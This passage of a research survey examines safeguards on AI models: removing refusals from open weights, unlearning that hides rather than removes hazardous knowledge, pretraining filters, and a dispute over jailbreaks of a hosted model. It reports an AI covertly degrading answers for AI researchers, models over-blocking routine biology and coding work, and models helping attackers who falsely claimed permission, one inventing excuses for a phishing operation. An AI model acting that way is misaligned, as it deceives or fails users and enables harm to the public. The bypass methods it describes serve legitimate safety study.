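ART made abliteration noticeably less effective but, used alone, did nothing against fine-tuning. Against the best combination, attackers still succeeded 43% of the time by one route and 67% by the other. On a small Gemma model, ART also raised false refusals from 0% to 11%, although it reduced them when added to TAR. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the main experiment, which used the same base model and test set. TAR's resistance to abliteration may therefore depend heavily on the details of its training.

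Work on these safeguards looks a lot like the cycle of attack and repair that moving defences into the weights was supposed to end. Researchers trained models against simulated fine-tuning, others found fine-tuning runs that the simulation had missed, and then a different kind of tampering bypassed the defence altogether. Researchers responded by adding that attack to the training. More recently, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scaled up the simulated attacks. As with adversarial training against prompts, the protection is strongest against the attacks simulated during training, and these can't cover every possible change to the weights.

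The comparison with patching a filter is inexact because abliteration and prefilling were already well known, rather than devised in response to SEAM. SEAM protected against too narrow a set of attacks, which better testing before publication could have revealed. TAR also lowered the success of fine-tuning by 26 points in the last experiment, and a defence that made tampering take enough effort could deter some attackers without being unbreakable. But the attacks that beat these defences took little effort, and the defence that resisted them best also damaged the model most.

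### No repair after release

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't repair their copies, and an attacker has no reason to install a corrected version. The developer may not learn that an attack has succeeded, because the attacker can carry it out on a private computer.

Attackers of open-weight models also gain an advantage over time, because they can use newly invented methods against weights that don't change after release. A safeguard for such a model has to last for as long as the model remains useful for causing harm, whereas one for a hosted model only has to last until the developer next repairs it.

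All useful testing therefore has to happen before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that auditors get full access to the weights and measure what the model can do after the worst tampering they can manage. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tampering tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public evidence that leading developers were thoroughly testing how dangerous their models become once the safeguards are removed.

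It isn't yet clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to seriously hinder misuse. The ICML version of Kuo and colleagues' *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". It criticises them for suppressing harmful answers while leaving the knowledge behind them in place. An attacker would gain much less by removing refusals from a model that lacked this knowledge.

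## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The strongest argument for removing the knowledge itself is that a jailbreak can only extract what a model has learned.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that makes this claim precise. Take a question whose answer $Y$ nobody could guess from general knowledge, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the developer has tried to remove the answer. The removal is complete if

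$$I(\theta';Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would look no different if the answer had been different. A standard theorem of information theory then deals with every jailbreak at once. For any attack $A$ that doesn't itself draw on the answer,

$$I(A(\theta');Y)\le I(\theta';Y)=0.$$

Role play, abliteration and fine-tuning on unrelated text all process the weights, and processing can't add information that the weights don't contain. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the attacker supplies the answer or a capable model could derive it from other information in its weights.

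It is difficult to keep all dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. Unlearning tries to do this and takes far less compute than filtering the pretraining data, because the developer doesn't have to train the model again from scratch.

### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weapons-related questions that TAR's developers later used. Li, Pan and colleagues argued that a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge would be safer even after a jailbreak because it would lack the knowledge an attacker wanted. The best-known version of their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model on a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of harmless text.

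Let $a_\theta(t)$ be the activations at a chosen layer after token $t$, and $a_0(t)$ the activations of the original model. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and a size $c$, then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert a_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{retain}}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert a_\theta(t)-a_0(t)\rVert^2\Big].$$

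The first term pulls the activations on all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive only noise. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The first version of the method, which steered activations towards those of a novice instead of towards noise, looked very successful. On Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also tested a larger model on two questions, using an automated search for adversarial suffixes. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

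### Hidden rather than removed

The knowledge was still in the weights. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked three versions of Zephyr. One had been trained with RMU, one with NPO, an unlearning method that makes the hazardous answers less likely, and one with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

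| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Erasing directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model about weapons, so RMU must have left nearly all the hazardous knowledge in place. RMU held up worse than refusal training against all four attacks, while NPO held up better. But NPO lowered the model's general knowledge score by six percentage points and still left much of the hazardous knowledge recoverable.

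The earlier automated search had probably failed because RMU's noise disrupted it. Łucki and colleagues warn that the standard version of this attack works poorly when the activations are noisy, and theirs worked after they modified it. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with image classifiers. Some of the recovered knowledge was hard to use, though, because with the optimised text the model often answered multiple-choice questions correctly but gave wrong and overconfident answers in conversation.

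Fine-tuning can't easily show whether unlearning removed facts from a model, because it can teach the model those same facts. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Any improvement on the 157 therefore had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

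After this retraining, models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, for every unlearning method tested that kept general performance close to normal. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because a model with no knowledge would still guess some answers correctly. For instance, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that regained 88% of that accuracy would score 52.8%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing gives a recovery of about 79%, which would still mean the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

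People could also recover some of the knowledge through an ordinary chat interface. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues describe a test by the company Scale AI in which experienced red-teamers with no technical background in biosecurity spent 240 hours on an RMU model. They got answers to 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, compared with 25.6% for six automated attacks combined. The comparison isn't even, because the people had more freedom than the programs, but they couldn't have extracted half the answers from a model that lacked the knowledge.

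Papers on newer unlearning methods still report better scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a paper from November 2026, presents a method that lowers accuracy on the WMDP questions more than RMU does, including on a model with 34 billion weights, and preserves slightly more general knowledge. However, RMU had also brought accuracy close to chance without removing the knowledge.

### Deep Ignorance

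*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of filtering. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on biological threats and some without it. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional material.

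The filter had two steps. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, and documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

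A program that always picked the longest option would have scored 46% on the original biosecurity questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, in which they compared the probability the model gave each option without showing it the options together. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and understanding.

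| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Term list only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Term list, with classifier in the final stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

Filtering brought the completion scores down to about chance. The multiple-choice scores fell only about halfway to chance, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for answering such questions. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model.

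The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the material throughout, and the paper reports that they did so more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers on the unfiltered model but didn't bring back any biothreat knowledge in the filtered ones, as we would expect if the knowledge had never been there. The released models also give researchers a comparison that the unlearning studies lacked, because these models never learned the material.

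The protection is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and continuing for a few thousand more steps would cost very little. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding good training material would be harder for an attacker, noting that the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But Li and colleagues say that money went to developing the questions, which experts wrote. The biology text used in the attack came from published papers, which are cheaper to collect. Material on building a weapon may be much harder to find, and the experiment can't show how much of it an attacker would need.

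The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biosecurity questions. That model had therefore learned much less about the subject than a leading model would, so there was less knowledge for the filter to keep out.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models false biology by mixing fabricated documents into the final stage of training. The attempt failed, and often raised the models' scores on the biosecurity questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

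### Filtering words instead of documents

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that filtering out whole documents could suppress a model's knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But a document filter must either discard a whole article because of one hazardous paragraph or keep the paragraph with the rest. Models can learn even from small fragments, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did when it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tested removing individual tokens.

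The researchers' models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked each medical token. In the stronger version of the method, a placeholder replaced these tokens and the model didn't learn to predict them. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. When asked about a medical condition, it might wrongly say that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

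To compare filters, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If the filtered model used $C$ and the unfiltered one needs only $C_0$, the slowdown is

$$S=\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

For the largest model, the slowdown $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for the use of filtering on larger models.

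The obstacle to an attacker is far smaller than 7,000-fold, though. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the one treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. The attacker starts with a model that has already learned English and biology and can train it only on medicine, which is much easier than teaching it medicine from the little medical text that filtering leaves in the pretraining data. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Both defenses weakened as models grew, but RMU weakened faster, so filtering's advantage over it increased.

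These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Labelling also gets harder, because their method relied on models much more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer at the frontier has no such model. When they deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text of every kind, but this makes the model somewhat less capable in general.

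Developers have used some filtering for years, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies they looked at had published precise details of what each had removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes filters for sexual content and personal data but leaves detecting individual harms to future versions.

### Safety pretraining

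Safety pretraining applies the same idea to behaviour. Developers remove or label toxic and harmful text so that the model learns safe behaviour from the start. The results have been less consistent than those for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini and colleagues' models, which were trained on data filtered for harmful content, were sometimes easier to jailbreak after refusal training than unfiltered models. In their own tests, the filtering didn't reliably help these models resist fine-tuning either. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that SafeLM, the safety-pretrained model it tested, was vulnerable to attacks that involve no training.

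This is probably because bad behaviour requires little specific knowledge. A model can produce an insult or agree to a harmful request without having read many examples, but it can't recite a laboratory protocol it has never seen. It may even need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise it. Success at keeping facts out of a model therefore shouldn't make us more confident that it will behave well.

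Removing facts doesn't have to make refusals worse. After being trained to refuse medical questions, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering may help because the model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar. But the model is poor at distinguishing one unfamiliar subject from another, so a developer couldn't easily have it refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

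### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the model read the dangerous text but controls where the knowledge goes. The developer divides the weights into a core $\theta_c$ and a removable part $\theta_r$. In a simple version, each training step on a text $x$ makes the updates

$$\theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c-\eta\,m(x)\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\mathcal L(x),\qquad \theta_r\leftarrow\theta_r-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_r}\mathcal L(x),$$

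where $\eta$ is the step size and $m(x)$ is 0 for text labelled dangerous and 1 for everything else. Dangerous text therefore changes only the removable part, which the developer deletes before release. A company could also keep the full model for vetted users, so one training run would serve both them and the public.

Gradient routing may handle unlabelled dangerous text better than filtering does. Once the removable part of the model has begun to specialise in a subject, the model may rely on it for unlabelled text on the same subject, leaving the core with less to learn. Rathi and Radford say this should happen in principle, but they did not test it. If some of the knowledge leaks into the core, deleting the removable part won't remove it, so the method needs the same fine-tuning tests as unlearning.

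Developers can also train a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one. The hidden knowledge doesn't show up in those outputs, so the new model shouldn't pick it up. Lee and colleagues found that this can match training on harmless data alone, but O'Brien and colleagues note that Lee's team tried it only on models with up to 500 million weights and attacked them for at most 500 steps.

### Measuring what an attacker could regain

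Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system for the attack.

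The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and specialist data. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. The altered model beat the experts' score of about 20%.

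The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3, a leading hosted model at the time, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

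The result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could regain. For example, Wallace and colleagues didn't try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, which would be the most direct way to undo a filter.

The study also shows that a weak filter may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Once the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the result fits the idea that half the material is enough to learn most of the subject. Deep Ignorance got its result by trying to remove all such material.

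### Supplying the missing facts

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can often still understand it when the prompt explains it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, and the combination resisted several other attacks better than either defence alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. An attacker can easily do both to an open-weight model, so filtering can't protect information that is available to read.

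How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could just read it. An expert could, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper and spot mistakes. In OpenAI's worst-case test, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the web browser, which suggests that access to outside sources can help a capable model a great deal.

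On a hosted service, the company can control the sources the model uses. It could keep hazardous papers in a database open only to vetted users, and give everyone else a model without the knowledge or the papers. Rathi and Radford add that a model will need to reason at length about unfamiliar material, which gives the company's classifiers more to detect. Filtering and outside defences would then support each other, because an attacker would have to get the facts past the classifiers before the model could use them.

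### Subjects that are hard to separate

In Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment, Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of the introductory virology that legitimate users need. The researchers didn't try unlearning chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage. The obvious remedy is to keep a second model, with nothing removed, for vetted users. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, and suggest that a developer could restore the missing subject fairly cheaply without retraining from scratch. They expect this to remain expensive for an attacker, although a well-funded one could presumably do this with an open-weight model.

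Filtering is harder to apply to computer security. The evidence for filtering comes from biology and medicine, where a model needs particular facts that it can't easily guess. Hacking depends more on skills that programmers use every day. The WMDP questions on cyberattacks, for example, test whether a model can reason about source code and interpret network traffic. A developer who filtered out everything that teaches these skills would end up with a poor programming assistant.

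OpenAI's worst-case test supports this. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss, a 2025 model, on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks it solved nothing without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have commercial reasons to fix these faults, and fixing them will make later models better at hacking even if the training data contains no hacking manuals.

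## Attacks and repairs on models in public use

A company can't easily remove a model's hacking skills without making it worse at ordinary programming, so it has to control how people use those skills. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Over the next three weeks, the company apologised for one safeguard, took the model offline because of a US government order, and brought it back with a new classifier.

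### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In April, it had limited a similar model to such organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into a program or network.

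Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

Most of the people affected probably meant no harm. Suppose that 5% of sessions trigger a classifier and that one session in 1,000 is malicious (an invented figure). Out of 100,000 sessions, 5,000 would trigger a classifier and at most 100 of those would be malicious, so at least 98% of the interruptions would affect innocent users. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

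Anthropic had made them strict on purpose, using what it calls a safety margin. Let a classifier give each request a score, with truly harmful requests scoring at least $H$. The developer blocks everything that scores $\beta$ or more, where $\beta$ is lower than $H$. A jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score by $d$ succeeds only if

$$H-d<\beta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d>H-\beta.$$

A wider margin $H-\beta$ forces the attacker to disguise the request more thoroughly, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between $\beta$ and $H$. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. It also says the company worries less about minor jailbreaks than universal ones, because a minor jailbreak gets the user an answer that falls inside the margin and is very unlikely to be harmful, while a universal one unlocks a whole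 class of dangerous abilities.

Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find them at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is $e^{-1000\lambda}$, which is 5% when $\lambda$ is about 0.003. The result is therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than about 330 hours to find on average, which is roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person or one week for a team of eight. More skilled attackers may be faster, since the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

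Another outside tester ran a static test of Fable 5, sending it single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

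### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made the model's answers worse, without telling the user, when it detected work on advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguard visible. Opus 4.8 would now answer flagged requests, and the user would see a notice each time.

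The company had hidden the safeguard to save time. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to develop because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, so the company could release it quickly with very few false refusals.

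This reasoning makes sense as far as attackers are concerned. Suppose each attempt takes time $c$ and gets past the safeguard with probability $p$, and checking whether an answer is any good takes time $v$. If the service announces every block, the attacker has to check only the first answer that arrives without a notice. If it hides them, the attacker has to check every answer. The expected times are

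$$\text{visible: }\frac{c}{p}+v,\qquad\qquad \text{hidden: }\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

In an invented example where each attempt takes one minute, each check takes two hours and one attempt in 50 succeeds, the attacker needs less than three hours against the visible safeguard and about 101 hours against the hidden one.

But honest users have to do the same checking. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the company weakened it, and has some reason to doubt answers that look good too. The advantage over attackers also disappears if checking is quick. For example, a program can measure how fast training code runs, and anyone can send the same question to a competing model.

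Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false refusals while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

### The export directive

By 12 June, people had reported several possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic. The company considered the resulting answers either harmless or minor findings that other models could also produce. That afternoon, the US government ordered it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose.

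The government did not explain its concern in the letter, but the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its repairs into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

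Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the company believed that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities.

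Anthropic's first statement slightly understated the findings. It described a demonstration involving a few known, minor vulnerabilities, but in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June, adding that every model it had tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government's side is less well documented. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The article also cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had. If the suspicion was right, a capable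 attacker already had the technique, but could apparently have got the same results from other models.

Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour because defenders need it. Someone who maintains a program has to find its flaws, repair them and test the repairs. A good test shows that the flaw was real, which also helps an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that she considered the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop.

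The same objection would apply to a defence built into the model's weights. A model trained to refuse still couldn't help repair a flaw without revealing information about it. If the developer had removed the model's knowledge of vulnerabilities, the model couldn't repair them at all.

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score higher on the last two, because the wording was simple and soon appeared in the press. The proposal leaves open how to combine the scores, so two people could agree on all four scores and still disagree about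 whether to withdraw a model.

### A repair in 19 days

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in exchange Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

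Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier, so it did not need to retrain the model. The 19 days include testing and negotiations with the government, and the technical work may have been quicker. Even so, the repair took much longer than the three days assumed in the earlier calculation of how long a system stays exposed. The model was offline in the meantime, which prevented attacks but also cut off every legitimate user.

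Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker could retry until an attempt got through, but Anthropic said the answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help. It gave no figure for variants of the technique, which matter more to an attacker who can adapt. When Peng and colleagues repaired their own classifier, it blocked new variants less reliably than the strategies it had learned from.

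The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders, and that prediction was at least partly right. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests were flagged, so it's hard to judge whether the repair was worth the additional false alarms.

### Loosening the safeguards again

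The disruption to harmless users was easier to see in biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) described the blocking as a running joke among users, some of whose sessions stopped mid-task.

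The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, which gives a rough idea of how many had been unnecessary. The new classifier must have let through at least that share of the requests the old one diverted. Most of these were probably everyday questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork, which Anthropic had rewritten the rules to allow. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but published no figure for how much the classifier missed. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists.

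The cybersecurity rules changed in September with the next version of the model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also calls this a 60% reduction in false positives, which isn't quite the same, because some of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic was allowing all its customers this use about three months after a way of getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities had led to that model's suspension.

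When users ask Fable 5.1 to develop exploits, test a network by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for flaws, it still passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic and its outside testers found no critical-severity jailbreak of these safeguards. The sequence suggests that Anthropic, when uncertain, first blocked too much, and then needed a few months of real use to work out what it could safely allow.

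Fable 5 became a regular part of some subscription plans on 20 July (Willison, 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, is now on general sale.

### What attackers actually type

The Fable 5 dispute was about a technique researchers had found. One of the best sources of evidence about criminals is an August 2026 analysis by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep logs of what their users type, and some attackers had left theirs exposed on the internet. Talos collected these logs, along with the instructions and programs the attackers had created.

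Attackers usually just claimed to have permission. Many said they owned the computers they were targeting, or described the work as part of a hacking competition or bug bounty. Some split a harmful project across several sessions, and one group described each step in neutral language that hid its purpose from the models. Talos found no elaborate encodings or other sophisticated techniques, and concluded that safeguards had provided little protection on any of the platforms.

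One person who wanted software to flood websites with traffic claimed to be testing a home network, and the model wrote the software. The model began to object as the real purpose became clearer, and kept objecting, but the person already had the basic software and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The refusals only made the software harder to maintain.

In another case, the operator of a bulk email system wanted to send misleading account notices to tens of millions of people. The model pointed out that many recipients had never signed up and described the messages as close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses came from users of an old website. The model accepted this without evidence, dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

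These failures differ from the attacks in most laboratory tests. A cipher or a code word disguises what the user wants, so a safeguard that understands the text better may catch it. But an honest security tester and a criminal can claim to own a server in exactly the same words, and a model can't tell whether the claim is true by reading it more carefully. In the email case, the model had evidence against the claim and ignored it, which better training might fix. If the conversation contains no such evidence, the service has to get it from outside the conversation.

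Bayes' rule puts this more exactly. Write $M$ for a malicious user, $B$ for a benign one and $E$ for some evidence, such as a claim of permission. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

If criminals claim permission as often as honest testers do, the last fraction is 1 and the claim should make no difference. Once attackers learn that a claim works, they will make it at least as often as honest users. A model therefore should not become more willing to help because of the claim, even if most people who make it are telling the truth.

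The logs Talos relied on come from people careless enough to expose them, so they may be poor evidence about more skilled attackers. They are also a collection of cases, not a sample of all attempts, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the hackers used mostly closed models. But the logs come largely from tools that rely on hosted models, so people who run their own models would be less likely to appear in them.

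We also can't tell from the analysis how well each kind of safeguard worked. Talos grouped together many products with different protections, and much of what the attackers asked for was ordinary programming. Even an excellent classifier for biological weapons might make no difference to any of these cases.

### Moving to another model

Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that refused a task and switch to an uncensored one, which did it. Security researchers call this displacement. Because of it, a company can protect its own model without preventing much harm.

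Suppose an attacker would gain $v_i$ from the unrestricted use of model $i$ and would have to spend $k_i$ getting past its safeguards. A rational attacker chooses the model with the largest difference, so the value of the attacker's best option is

$$U=\max_i\,(v_i-k_i).$$

The table gives an example with invented numbers. An attacker can choose between a leading hosted model worth 100, a weaker hosted model worth 80 and an open-weight model worth 70, which has no effective safeguards.

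| Protection | Leading hosted model | Weaker hosted model | Open-weight model | Attacker's best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Little on either hosted model | 100 − 10 = 90 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 70 | 90 |
| Strong on the leading model only | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 70 | 75 |
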